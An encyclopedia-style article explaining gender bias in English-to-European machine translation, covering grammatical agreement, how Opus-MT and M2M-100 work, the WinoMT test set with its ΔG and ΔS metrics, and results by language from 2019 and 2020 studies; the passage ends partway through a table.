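# Gender bias in machine translation across target languages: Opus-MT, M2M-100 and the Slavic, Romance and Germanic languages

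## How languages mark gender and how Opus-MT and M2M-100 translate

Gender bias in machine translation is the systematic tendency of translation software to give people in a text the wrong gender, or to choose one gender where the source text leaves it open. It is clearest when the source is English and the target language (the language translated into) has grammatical gender, because the software must choose a masculine or feminine form for words that have a single form in English. Researchers have measured the bias in commercial services such as Google Translate and in free systems, including Opus-MT and M2M-100, which they have tested on Slavic, Romance and Germanic languages.

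In the English sentence *The new doctor said that she was tired*, only *she* shows the doctor's gender. In the translations below, bold marks feminine forms and italics mark masculine ones.

| Language | The doctor is a woman | The doctor is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | **La nueva doctora** dijo que estaba **cansada**. | *El nuevo doctor* dijo que estaba *cansado*. |
| German | **Die** neue **Ärztin** sagte, dass **sie** müde war. | *Der* neue *Arzt* sagte, dass *er* müde war. |
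| Czech | **Nová lékařka řekla**, že je **unavená**. | *Nový lékař řekl*, že je *unavený*. |
| Russian | *Новый врач* **сказала**, что **она устала**. | *Новый врач сказал*, что *он устал*. |

Spanish and Czech normally drop the subject pronoun, so only the word endings show the gender that the English pronoun marked. German keeps the pronoun, but its adjectives do not show gender here, since *neue* is the same after *der* and *die*, and *müde* does not change after *war*. In Russian, by contrast, speakers also use the masculine noun *врач* (vrach, "doctor") for women, because the feminine *врачиха* sounds rude, as Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. A correct Russian sentence about a woman can therefore combine a masculine noun with a feminine verb.

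### Grammatical gender and agreement

Grammatical gender is a class of nouns that other words must agree with. Every Spanish noun is masculine or feminine, even nouns for things, such as the feminine *mesa* (table). German and the Slavic languages also have a neuter. A noun's grammatical gender usually, but not always, matches the gender of the person it refers to, which is why a translation can get somebody's gender wrong. Spanish *víctima* (victim) is feminine even when the victim is a man, and German *Mädchen* (girl) is neuter.

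The matching itself is called agreement, and languages differ in which words take part. The table gives masculine and feminine forms in the singular.

| Target language | Articles | Adjectives | Past-tense verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | yes: *el / la* | yes: *cansado / cansada* | no: *dijo* |
| French | yes: *le / la* | yes: *heureux / heureuse* | some: *est arrivé / est arrivée* |
| Italian | yes: *il / la* | yes: *stanco / stanca* | some: *è arrivato / è arrivata* |
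| German | yes: *der / die* | only before a noun: *ein neuer / eine neue* | no: *sagte* |
| Czech | has none | yes: *nový / nová* | yes: *řekl / řekla* |
| Polish | has none | yes: *nowy / nowa* | yes: *powiedział / powiedziała* |
| Ukrainian | has none | yes: *новий / нова* | yes: *сказав / сказала* |
| Russian | has none | yes: *новый / новая* | yes: *сказал / сказала* |

In the French and Italian rows, "some" refers to verbs like *arrive*, which form this past tense with "to be". Most verbs form it with "to have" and don't show the subject's gender. In the four Slavic languages, every verb in the past singular shows gender, even after "I", so translating "I said" requires choosing a gender for the speaker.

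The "yes" cells have exceptions. Spanish *inteligente* (intelligent), French *jeune* (young) and Italian *giovane* (young) have the same form for both genders. The French and Italian definite articles contract to *l'* before a vowel, so *l'architecte* could refer to a man or a woman. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) lists this contraction among the difficulties for software that identifies gender in translations. Some occupations also lack an accepted feminine noun in one or more of the languages.

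These differences affect where in a sentence the model has to choose a gender. In Spanish, it usually has to choose at the article, the first word. In a Russian sentence with a noun like *врач* ("doctor"), it may not have to choose until the verb. Staliūnaitė and colleagues repeatedly sampled Opus-MT translations of a sentence about a female courier. The noun *перевозчик* was masculine every time, but the verb for "thanked" was sometimes feminine (*поблагодарила*) and sometimes masculine (*поблагодарил*). A test that checks only the noun would score all of those translations as masculine.

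### Ambiguous and unambiguous sentences

An unambiguous sentence settles a person's gender, usually with "he" or "she". An ambiguous one leaves it open. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example *The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair*. With *she* or *he* the mechanic's gender is fixed. With *they* it is open, and both *la mecánica* and *el mecánico* are acceptable in Spanish. (The tests discussed here deal with masculine and feminine forms only, and treat *they* as compatible with either.)

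A system's gender accuracy is the share of unambiguous sentences for which it chooses the correct gender. In an ambiguous sentence, no single choice is an error, so researchers can detect bias only from a pattern over many sentences or from how strongly the system prefers one form over the other.

A sentence can specify one person's gender but not another's. In *The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation*, an example from Stanovsky and colleagues, *her* refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman and the nurse's gender is unknown. Their correct Spanish version begins with *La doctora*. Their biased version has *el doctor* and *la enfermera*, which contradicts the English about the doctor, while the choice for the nurse is only a guess. The sentence is typical of WinoMT, a test set they assembled from two earlier ones. It has 3,888 English sentences with occupation nouns and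 a pronoun that refers to one of the people. Working out which person the pronoun refers to is not hard for people, who agreed on roughly 95% of the sentences in the two earlier sets.

### The masculine default and the stereotype effect

A translation system can choose the wrong gender because of two biases, which often produce the same output. The masculine default is a tendency to choose masculine forms regardless of occupation or context. The stereotype effect is a tendency to choose the gender usually associated with an occupation, even when the context contradicts it. If a system translates *The nurse said that she was tired* using *el enfermero* (male nurse), only the masculine default of these two can explain the error, because the pronoun and the stereotype both indicate a woman.

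*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) includes two Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. ChatGPT translated a housekeeper called *he* in the English as the feminine *la governante*, which occupational stereotypes could explain but a masculine default could not. It translated a farmer called *she* as the masculine *il contadino*, which either could explain. Most of the well-known examples, such as those with female doctors and mechanics, are like the second, so they cannot be used to distinguish stereotyping from a masculine default.

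Both tendencies also appear in ambiguous sentences. English *you are beautiful* and *you are smart* do not specify the person's gender, yet *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports French translations with feminine *belle* for the first and masculine *intelligent* for the second. A masculine default alone would have made both masculine. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) found what it called male defaults in Google Translate's translations from languages such as Hungarian, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

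Separating the effect of the pronoun from that of the stereotype requires sentences with all four combinations of the two. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), Manna and colleagues give figures for these combinations from an earlier experiment on Opus-MT's English-to-Italian translations. The percentages are gender accuracy on WinoMT sentences.

| Occupation | The English has "he" | The English has "she" |
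|---|---|---|
| Associated with men | 77.3% | 9.2% |
| Associated with women | 59.1% | 34.1% |

The columns show the effect of stereotypes. In occupations associated with women, Opus-MT's accuracy is 18 points lower for men and 25 points higher for women. The bottom row shows the masculine default. If stereotypes alone explained the errors, Opus-MT would translate female housekeepers and librarians more accurately than male ones, but its accuracy is 25 points higher for the men. All four figures are probably somewhat too low, because the scoring software counts a translation as wrong whenever it cannot detect a gender. If the software misses feminine forms more often than masculine ones, that would also inflate the gap, but it is unlikely to explain its full size.

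A stricter measure in the same work uses pairs of sentences that differ only in *he* and *she*, and counts a pair as correct only if both translations are correct. Opus-MT translated 6.1% of pairs correctly, so changing the pronoun seldom produced the right change in the noun. Of the correct pairs, 82.3% involved occupations associated with women. This is consistent with a strong masculine default, in which the model can produce the masculine form for almost any occupation but produces the feminine form mainly for occupations stereotyped as female.

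Masculine defaults also occur when the source text makes gender explicit, so English's limited gender marking cannot fully explain them. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) tested translation out of German, where the noun itself often shows that a person is a woman, and found that most systems were still biased.

### How an encoder-decoder model arrives at a form

Opus-MT and M2M-100 are both encoder-decoder models, neural networks in two parts. Fan, Bhosale and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation*, the paper that introduced M2M-100, describe how such a network translates:

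1. A preprocessing program splits the source sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The encoder converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and, layer by layer, updates every vector using all the others. This updating is called self-attention, and it is how information from *she* can reach the vector for *doctor*.
3. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the encoder's vectors and the tokens already written.
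4. A search procedure keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations (five, in Fan and colleagues' experiments) and outputs the best complete one.

In their notation, with W for the source tokens, H for the encoder's vectors, v for the target tokens and ℓₛ and ℓₜ for the source and target languages, steps 2 and 3 are:

H = encoder(W, ℓₛ)

vᵢ₊₁ = decoder(H, ℓₜ, v₁, …, vᵢ)

Training adjusts the network to make human translations as probable as possible given their source sentences. This procedure does not handle gender separately. When a Spanish sentence could begin with *El* or *La*, the network gives each token a probability learned from its training text, where one may appear far more often than the other in translations of sentences containing "doctor".

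The encoder processes the whole English sentence before the decoder writes anything, so a pronoun that comes several words after *doctor* can still affect how *doctor* is translated. The gender chosen depends on how much information about *she* ends up in the vectors and how strongly the training text favours *el doctor*. The search in step 4 can then exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose the masculine version of a sentence has a probability of 60% and the feminine version 40%. A search that finds the most probable version will choose the masculine one every time, and a user who sees only the output cannot tell whether its probability was 60% or 99%.

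Each token depends on the ones before it, so an initial *La* makes *doctora* and *cansada* much more likely. A sentence can still mix genders, as in a Google Translate output quoted by Stanovsky and colleagues, where a female baker is *el panadero* (masculine) and, a few words later, *ella* ("she"). The pronoun was translated correctly but did not affect the noun's gender.

### Opus-MT and M2M-100

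Opus-MT is a family of translation models from the University of Helsinki. It included over 1,000 pretrained models when Tiedemann and Thottingal (2020) presented the project in *OPUS-MT*, and Tiedemann, Aulamo and colleagues (2022) reported more than 2,300, of which 744 were multilingual. Most of the models translate one language pair in one direction, so English to Spanish and English to Russian are separate models, each trained on its own text from OPUS, a public collection of translated documents. With a multilingual model, users choose the output language by putting a short language tag in front of the English sentence.

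The individual Opus-MT models are small. Each has six encoder layers and six decoder layers and takes up about 298 megabytes, according to Hugging Face's *MarianMT* documentation. At the usual four bytes per parameter (an adjustable number in the network), that is about 75 million parameters. *MILPaC* (2023), a benchmark for translating Indian legal texts, reports 74 million for the Opus-MT model that translates from English into many languages.

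Facebook AI released M2M-100 in October 2020. "M2M" stands for "many-to-many", because one network translates directly between any two of 100 languages, in 9,900 directions. Facebook AI trained it on 7.5 billion sentence pairs, mostly mined from the web. All the languages share one vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The encoder receives a token for the source language, and the decoder receives one for the target language. Hugging Face's *M2M100 1.2B* page explains that the user sets the target language by forcing its token to be the first one the decoder generates. The network uses the same parameters to translate into Czech as into Italian, and only this token differs.

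M2M-100 has three main sizes, which *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) lists as 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues also built a 15.4-billion-parameter version by adding language-specific decoder layers to the largest model. In their general scheme for such layers, Russian, Polish, Czech, German, French, Spanish and Italian each have enough training text for their own layer, while Ukrainian shares one with languages of similar vocabulary.

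Sharing a network lets one language benefit from another's data. Fan and colleagues' most striking example is English and Belarusian, where M2M-100 scored 12.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 3.2 for a network trained on that pair alone. They attribute the gain to the large amount of Russian in the training data. But across translation out of English, the 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 24.1, slightly below the 24.5 of separate bilingual networks. M2M-100's main advantage is on language pairs without English, which most gender tests do not use.

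If Opus-MT translates references to women more accurately into Spanish than into Russian, the cause could be the languages or the different training histories of the two networks. M2M-100 removes the second possibility because it uses one network for all its languages, but the amount of training text still varies by language. A difference between Opus-MT and M2M-100 on one target language is weak evidence about the effect of putting many languages into one network, because the smallest M2M-100 has more than five times as many parameters as a typical Opus-MT model and different training data.

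Opus-MT and M2M-100 are now old systems, and large language models have overtaken them in translation quality. Most of these models have no separate encoder and translate by continuing a text that contains the request and the source sentence. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared the two older systems with Tower+ 9B, an open language model that is strong at translation, using COMET, an automatic quality score trained on human ratings. For translation into Spanish, Tower+ scored 89.1, Opus-MT 84.9 and M2M-100 84.5. The gap was far wider for Ukrainian, where Tower+ scored 92.3, Opus-MT 70.8 and M2M-100 76.5.

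A model that translates better does not necessarily handle gender better. In Manna and colleagues' Italian test, TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, reached a gender accuracy of 58.6%, well above Opus-MT's 42.6% but slightly below the 60.9% of mBART, another older encoder-decoder model. TowerInstruct has only seven billion parameters and is built on Llama 2, from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about the much larger models of late 2026.

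Researchers keep testing Opus-MT and M2M-100 partly because they are convenient. Both are free, their smaller versions run on modest hardware, and people still use them. Hugging Face counted 39,862 downloads of the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M-100 in one month of 2026. Because the parameters are available, a researcher can compare the probabilities of *la* and *el*, or alter the encoder and measure what changes, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues did with Opus-MT. The two models also differ in design. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) studied them alongside mBART and NLLB to cover a range from a single translation direction to more than 200 languages. A downloaded model also stays the same between tests, while an online service may change.

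## The 2019 test of eight target languages

Until 2019, evidence of gender bias in translation out of English came mainly from small studies of online services. Stanovsky and colleagues designed WinoMT to measure this bias in many languages using the same sentences and scores. They tested four commercial services (Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN) in Spanish, French, Italian, German, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew and Arabic, and two academic models in French and German. Opus-MT and M2M-100 appeared in 2020, and researchers have since tested both on WinoMT.

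### The sentences

The two older test sets inside WinoMT, both from 2018, are for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Neither involves translation, but a system translating into Spanish faces the same problem, because it must link *her* to the right person to choose reliably between *doctor* and *doctora*.

Winogender, the smaller set, comes from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). It has two sentence templates for each of 60 occupations. In the pair for "paramedic", the paramedic performs CPR on a passenger either "even though she knew it was too late", where *she* is the paramedic, or "even though she was already dead", where *she* is the passenger. Each template comes with *she*, *he* and *they*, and with either a specific second person or just "someone", which makes 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences.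 The 240 with *they* are WinoMT's neutral sentences.

The other 3,168 sentences come from WinoBias, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence names two occupations from a list of 40. In *The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients*, *he* refers to the physician. If the sentence ends with "he had good credentials" instead, *he* refers to the secretary. The grammar doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a translation system needs some knowledge of offices to get them right. In other WinoBias sentences, the grammar is enough to identify the person. A wrong gender in the translation can therefore mean that the system linked the pronoun to the wrong person or that it ignored the pronoun.

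Every WinoBias sentence has a version with a masculine pronoun and one with a feminine pronoun. Zhao and colleagues call a version pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the gender of most US workers in the occupation it refers to, and anti-stereotypical if it does not. Any majority is enough, so editors, 52% of whom were women, count as a female occupation, as do nurses, at 90%. The labels are based on US workers even when the target language is Russian or Italian, regardless of the associations in the Russian or Italian training text.

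*Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives the resulting totals as 1,826 sentences about men, 1,822 about women and 240 neutral ones. Of these 3,888 sentences, 1,584 are pro-stereotypical, 1,584 are anti-stereotypical and the 720 from Winogender are neither.

### One sentence through the procedure

Take *The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure*, with Spanish as the target language.

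1. **Translate.** The system produces *El doctor le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento*.
2. **Align the words.** A program called fast_align links each English word to its Spanish counterpart, using patterns it has learned from the full set of translations. WinoMT's annotation marks the doctor as the person *her* refers to, so the only link that matters is the one from "doctor" to *doctor*.
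3. **Read the gender.** A morphological analyser, software that reads a word's gender, number and case from its form, labels *El doctor* masculine.
4. **Compare.** The annotation says female and the translation is masculine, so the sentence counts as an error.

The procedure ignores the nurse and the quality of the rest of the translation. It needs no human reference translation, so researchers could extend it to more languages with little extra work. Steps 2 and 3 produce some errors, but native speakers agreed with the automatic label in about 87% of a sample. Step 3 checks only the occupation, so it probably also marks correct Russian translations as wrong when they use *врач* with a feminine verb.

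### Gender accuracy, ΔG and ΔS

Stanovsky and colleagues calculated gender accuracy over all 3,888 sentences, including the neutral ones:

gender accuracy = correct sentences / all sentences

The gender gap, ΔG, compares the F1 scores for men and women. F1 combines recall and precision. For the masculine score, recall is the share of sentences about men that the system translated as masculine, and precision is the share of its masculine translations that are about men. The feminine score is calculated the same way.

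F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ΔG = F1 (masculine) − F1 (feminine)

The stereotype gap, ΔS, compares the two halves of WinoBias:

ΔS = accuracy (pro-stereotypical) − accuracy (anti-stereotypical)

All three have a maximum of 100. A positive ΔG means the system translates mentions of men better than mentions of women, and a positive ΔS means it does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype.

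The 2019 paper describes ΔS as another difference in F1. But Stanovsky and colleagues also plotted Google Translate's accuracy on the two halves, and the difference between those accuracies matches their reported ΔS in all eight languages, to within rounding. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (2020) define ΔS by accuracy and ΔG by F1, as above.

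Other papers also change the definition of ΔG. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as accuracy on men minus accuracy on women. Accuracy on men is masculine recall, so this ΔG should equal the difference in recall, which the paper reports separately. But for the same M2M-100 translations, it gives a ΔG of 26.8 and a recall difference of 53.9, about twice as large. Its ΔG is probably still a difference in F1, despite the definition. ΔG values from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula.

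### A translator that always writes the masculine

Suppose a translator makes every occupation noun masculine, and the analyser reads every noun correctly. It gets all 1,826 sentences about men right and everything else wrong, so its gender accuracy is 1,826 / 3,888, or 47%. Without the neutral sentences it would be 50%. (A test set with more men than women would reward it with a higher score.)

The translator's masculine recall is 100% and its masculine precision is 47%, which gives a masculine F1 of 64. Its feminine F1 is zero, so ΔG is 64, higher than for any system in the 2019 test. But ΔS is about zero, because half of the sentences in both the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets are about men, and the translator therefore scores about 50% on each set.

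The table compares it with two other imaginary translators, leaving out the neutral sentences.

| Translator | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | about 0 | 100 |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The best possible translator can have a ΔS of zero, but so can one that never writes a feminine noun. Any translator that ignores the pronoun scores 50%, because each sentence occurs once with *he* and once with *she*, and the translator gets one of the two right.

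A masculine default limits ΔS even when some translations are feminine. A system can follow stereotypes about women's occupations only by translating some nouns as feminine. Those occupations make up half of the WinoBias sentences, so ΔS is at most twice the share of feminine translations. If 5% of the translations are feminine, ΔS cannot exceed 10.

Saunders and Byrne's English-to-Spanish model had an accuracy of 49.6%, a ΔG of 36.7 and a ΔS of only 2.0. They attribute the low ΔS to the model producing more than six masculine nouns for every feminine one. This imbalance is only part of the explanation, because a model with one feminine noun in seven could still have a ΔS of up to 29. Microsoft Translator's Spanish output had almost the same ΔG (36.8) but a ΔS of 23.2. Saunders and Byrne's model must also have distributed its few feminine nouns with little relation to occupational stereotypes.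 They recommend reporting the ratio of masculine to feminine translations alongside ΔS, which would make such cases easy to spot.

The same limit affects the common claim that better translation systems rely more on stereotypes. Lee and colleagues reached this conclusion after comparing seven multilingual models. Models with higher translation quality had higher gender accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and a lower ΔG (−0.97), but a higher ΔS (0.91). Averaged over ten target languages, M2M-100 had an accuracy of 49.7% and a ΔS of 18.1, while Meta's newer NLLB-200 had 62.4% and 24.9. But these averages could also reflect a weaker masculine default, because a model that rarely writes feminine nouns has little room for a large ΔS.

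### Results by language

These are Google Translate's scores from 2019. The columns for the two halves of WinoBias give gender accuracy.

| Target language | Gender accuracy | ΔG | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 80% | 54% | 26.7 |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 67% | 46% | 21.3 |
| Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 52% | 30% | 21.5 |
| German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 69% | 57% | 12.5 |
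| Russian | 37.7% | 36.8 | 44% | 33% | 11.4 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 43.6 | 46% | 35% | 10.8 |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 76% | 38% | 37.8 |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 43.7 | 60% | 44% | 16.1 |

Accuracy is more than 20 points higher for French and German than for Russian and Ukrainian. Italian is within two points of both Slavic languages, so the results do not separate Slavic from Western European languages.

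The other three services had the following scores in the European languages, in the order gender accuracy / ΔG / ΔS.

| Target language | Amazon | Microsoft | SYSTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 55.2 / 17.7 / 24.9 | 44.7 / 36.4 / 29.7 | 45.0 / 44.0 / 9.4 |
| Spanish | 59.4 / 15.4 / 22.3 | 47.3 / 36.8 / 23.2 | 45.6 / 46.3 / 15.0 |
| Italian | 42.4 / 27.8 / 18.5 | 39.8 / 39.8 / 17.0 | 38.9 / 47.5 / 9.4 |
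| German | 62.4 / 12.0 / 16.7 | 74.1 / 0.0 / 30.2 | 48.6 / 34.5 / 10.3 |
| Russian | 39.7 / 34.7 / 9.2 | 36.8 / 42.1 / 8.5 | 37.3 / 44.1 / 9.3 |
| Ukrainian | no model | 41.3 / 46.9 / 11.8 | 28.9 / 22.4 / 12.9 |

Accuracy was below 40% for Russian and below 43% for Italian in all four services. For French it varied much more, from 44.7% to 63.6%, so the choice of service mattered about as much as the choice of language. German had the highest accuracy in three of the four services. Stanovsky and colleagues suggest that its similarity to English may be the reason, but they did not test this, and the academic German model reached only 52.5%.

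The Slavic and Western European languages differ most consistently in ΔS. It never exceeds 12.9 in Russian or Ukrainian but reaches 30.2 in the Western European languages. On its own, this would suggest that translations into Slavic languages were less stereotyped.

### Whether a masculine default explains the Slavic scores

Google's Russian translations were less accurate than its French ones by 36 points on the pro-stereotypical half of WinoBias and 21 points on the anti-stereotypical half. ΔS is smaller in Russian because the accuracy gap between the two languages is larger on the sentences where stereotypes would have helped. A masculine default has this effect because it removes the correct feminine forms for nurses and secretaries along with the incorrect ones.

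Accuracy and ΔG can be used together to estimate roughly the scores for each gender, assuming that all the neutral sentences count as errors and most are translated as masculine. By this estimate, Google Translate was right for about 70% of the men and 11% of the women in Russian, and about 80% and 55% in French. The Russian result for women is close to the imaginary translator's score of zero.

SYSTRAN's ΔG was about 44 in both French and Russian, and its ΔS was nearly the same in the two languages, at 9.4 and 9.3. Across the six European languages, ΔG was above 40 in seven cases, three of them in Romance languages, and ΔS was no higher than 15 in any of the seven. A low ΔS therefore accompanied a strong masculine default in Romance languages too, so Slavic grammar is unlikely to reduce stereotyping.

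Google's Italian translations had nearly the same accuracy and ΔG as its Russian ones, but twice the ΔS. Both languages had a strong masculine default, so the difference must come from which occupations were still translated with feminine nouns. In Italian, these were mostly occupations associated with women, and the masculine default alone does not explain why.

Accuracy in Russian, Ukrainian and Italian is also too low for ignored pronouns to be the only cause, since a translator that ignored every pronoun and always chose the masculine would still score 47%, not 38%. Another cause is that the procedure counts a translation as wrong if the analyser finds no gender. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) reports that this happened with about 13% of Russian translations but under 2% of German ones. At that rate, the always-masculine translator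 would score about 41% in Russian. This accounts for much of the shortfall, and it means that part of the gap between Russian and German came from differences between the analysers for the two languages. SYSTRAN's accuracy of 28.9% in Ukrainian is so low that its ΔG and ΔS are probably poor measures of bias.

### Later systems on the same sentences

The commercial services have changed since 2019, so these scores no longer describe them. Opus-MT's English-to-Italian model is closer to the old figures. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* reports that it is 55.7% accurate on the pro-stereotypical half and 34.2% accurate on the anti-stereotypical half. Its ΔS is therefore 21.5, the same as Google's for Italian in 2019.

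The problem with ΔS persists with language models. Manna and colleagues compared TowerInstruct with Llama 2, the general model it is built on. Tuning raised accuracy on women in Italian from 23.3% to 52.0% and lowered it on men from 80.8% to 72.9%. ΔS changed little, from 24.7 to 26.2, so anyone looking only at ΔS would have missed the largest change in the experiment. To measure the default gender directly, Manna and colleagues replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with *they* and counted the genders in the translations. Llama 2 used the masculine in 85% of cases and TowerInstruct in 75%.

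*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) adapted WinoMT to Basque and translated it into Spanish and French with several systems, including a larger model, OpenAI's GPT 5. All of them favoured masculine nouns for occupations. Because Basque has no grammatical gender, this is evidence that the masculine default persists, but the results cannot be compared directly with the scores for English.

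### "Pretty" and "handsome"

Stanovsky and colleagues also tried to correct the translations by changing the English. They put "pretty" before each woman's occupation and "handsome" before each man's, so the example became *The pretty doctor asked the nurse to help her*. They then ran the new sentences through Google Translate.

| Target language | Original accuracy | With adjectives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
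| Spanish | 53.1% | 63.5% | +10.4 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 48.9% | +11.2 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 42.9% | +4.5 |

Stanovsky and colleagues report in their conference slides that accuracy improved for most of the languages and systems they tried, by 8.6 points on average. The female baker whom Google had translated as *el panadero* became *la panadera bonita*. Bakers are 65% female in the statistics behind WinoBias, so a masculine default explains the original error better than the stereotype does.

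In Russian, 11.2 points is about 435 sentences. The original errors in these sentences cannot have come from a lack of suitable words, since the system produced the right gender once it had a stronger cue. The pronoun had already given the same information, but it was further from the noun, and using it required working out whom it referred to. An adjective directly before the noun avoids that step.

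The adjectives also introduce their own stereotype. "Pretty" probably occurs in the training text mostly with feminine nouns, which could outweigh the association between doctors and men. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the position of the cue and how much from this association. Adding "female" and "male" instead would have helped to separate the two effects. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) later examined word associations with a version of WinoMT that adds stereotypical adjectives and verbs.

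The method is impractical as a remedy because someone has to know whom each pronoun refers to before adding the adjective. It also left Russian only two points above the score of a translator that always chooses the masculine, and Ukrainian still below it. Ukrainian gained less than half as much as Russian, although the two languages mark gender on the same kinds of words and the researchers used the same analyser for both. Differences in vocabulary or in Google's training text are more plausible explanations than grammar.

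## The 2020 test of Czech, German, Polish and Russian

The 2019 test covered two Slavic languages, Russian and Ukrainian, and both had low scores. In 2020, Kocmi and colleagues extended WinoMT to Czech and Polish and ran it on systems entered in the news translation competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. They scored 12 systems for Czech, 13 for German, 14 for Polish and eight for Russian. Four of the systems were commercial services, listed under anonymous names such as "online-a". Opus-MT and M2M-100 were not among the entries, so the results are mainly useful for comparing languages.

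### Word lists for Czech and Polish

With existing tools, the procedure from 2019 found no gender for about 10–15% of the Czech and Polish sentences. Two of the researchers, native speakers of Czech and Polish, therefore listed the most common translations of each occupation by hand, in every grammatical case. The new procedure had four steps:

1. The alignment program finds the word that translates the occupation.
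2. If that word is on the list for one gender only, the list settles the gender.
3. If the word is missing from the list, or could be either gender, a morphological analyser decides from the context.
4. If the analyser finds no gender either, the label is "unknown" and the sentence counts as an error.

For "chef", the Czech list includes masculine *šéf*, *šéfa* and *šéfem* and feminine *šéfka*, *šéfce* and *šéfkou*. "Cashier" is harder to classify, because *pokladní* can refer to a man or a woman, and only some case forms, such as *pokladního*, are clearly masculine. The lists were enough to classify all but 284 of 46,656 Czech translations and all but 1,533 of 47,267 Polish ones.

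Kocmi and colleagues also counted Czech nouns with the same form for both genders, such as *vedoucí* (supervisor), as correct. In Polish, they accepted a masculine noun after *pani* ("Mrs"), as in *pani weterynarz* for a female vet, because some occupations have no common feminine noun. The Russian procedure had no word list and probably counted many comparable translations as errors.

The test sets also differed across languages. Kocmi and colleagues dropped WinoMT's 240 neutral sentences for Czech and Polish, because neither language has a neutral form for occupations. They also removed a few hard-to-translate words, such as "advisee" and "mover". This left 3,418 sentences for Czech and 3,136 for Polish. It is unclear why the Polish set lost more sentences, since they name fewer excluded words for it. They describe no exclusions for German or Russian, so those scores presumably cover all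 3,888 sentences.

### Results by language

Six systems translated into all four languages. The table gives their gender accuracy, followed by ΔG.

| System | Czech | German | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | 78.7 / 4.7 | 75.9 / −1.9 | 68.2 / 14.5 | 43.2 / 28.1 |
| online-z | 72.2 / 8.2 | 73.6 / 0.6 | 65.9 / 16.0 | 44.4 / 25.6 |
| online-a | 63.3 / 21.7 | 74.5 / 0.1 | 53.7 / 37.8 | 39.1 / 35.9 |
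| online-g | 62.0 / 22.5 | 62.2 / 12.0 | 67.3 / 17.5 | 47.7 / 16.2 |
| online-b | 56.9 / 29.7 | 68.3 / 2.9 | 57.7 / 31.9 | 37.8 / 36.9 |
| zlabs-nlp | 49.9 / 38.3 | 71.9 / 1.1 | 46.1 / 50.3 | 36.3 / 37.8 |

Accuracy differed among the Slavic languages. The phone maker OPPO's system was more accurate in Czech than in German, but scored 35 points lower in Russian than in Czech. All six systems were least accurate in Russian. The order of the other three languages varied by system, and online-g was most accurate in Polish.

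The next table gives the range over all the systems, with the median accuracy.

| Target language | Systems | Gender accuracy | Median accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 12 | 49.9 to 83.6% | 72.4% | 2.2 to 38.3 | 16.3 to 34.5 |
| German | 13 | 49.5 to 75.9% | 69.7% | −1.9 to 34.5 | 5.9 to 24.5 |
| Polish | 14 | 46.1 to 71.2% | 65.8% | 11.8 to 50.3 | 4.3 to 35.1 |
| Russian | 8 | 34.1 to 47.7% | 41.2% | 16.2 to 37.8 | 6.7 to 17.5 |

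Czech has the highest median partly because strong systems entered for Czech but not for German. The six shared systems averaged 71% accuracy in German, 64% in Czech, 60% in Polish and 41% in Russian. CUNI-DocTransformer, a Czech system from Charles University in Prague, was the most accurate in the test at 83.6%, compared with 78.0% for the university's CUNI-Transformer. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on whole documents, rather than separate sentences, may have helped CUNI-DocTransformer learn whom pronouns refer to.

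In 2020, the median ΔS was 27 in Czech and 28 in Polish, compared with 17 in German and 12 in Russian. The low ΔS that Russian and Ukrainian had in 2019 is therefore not a general feature of Slavic languages. Czech and Polish systems produced enough feminine nouns for stereotypes to have a visible effect.

A newer system shows a similar split. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) tested ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation. Before debiasing, it had the following WinoMT scores.

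| ALMA-R | German | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔG | 3.7 | 2.1 | 25.7 |
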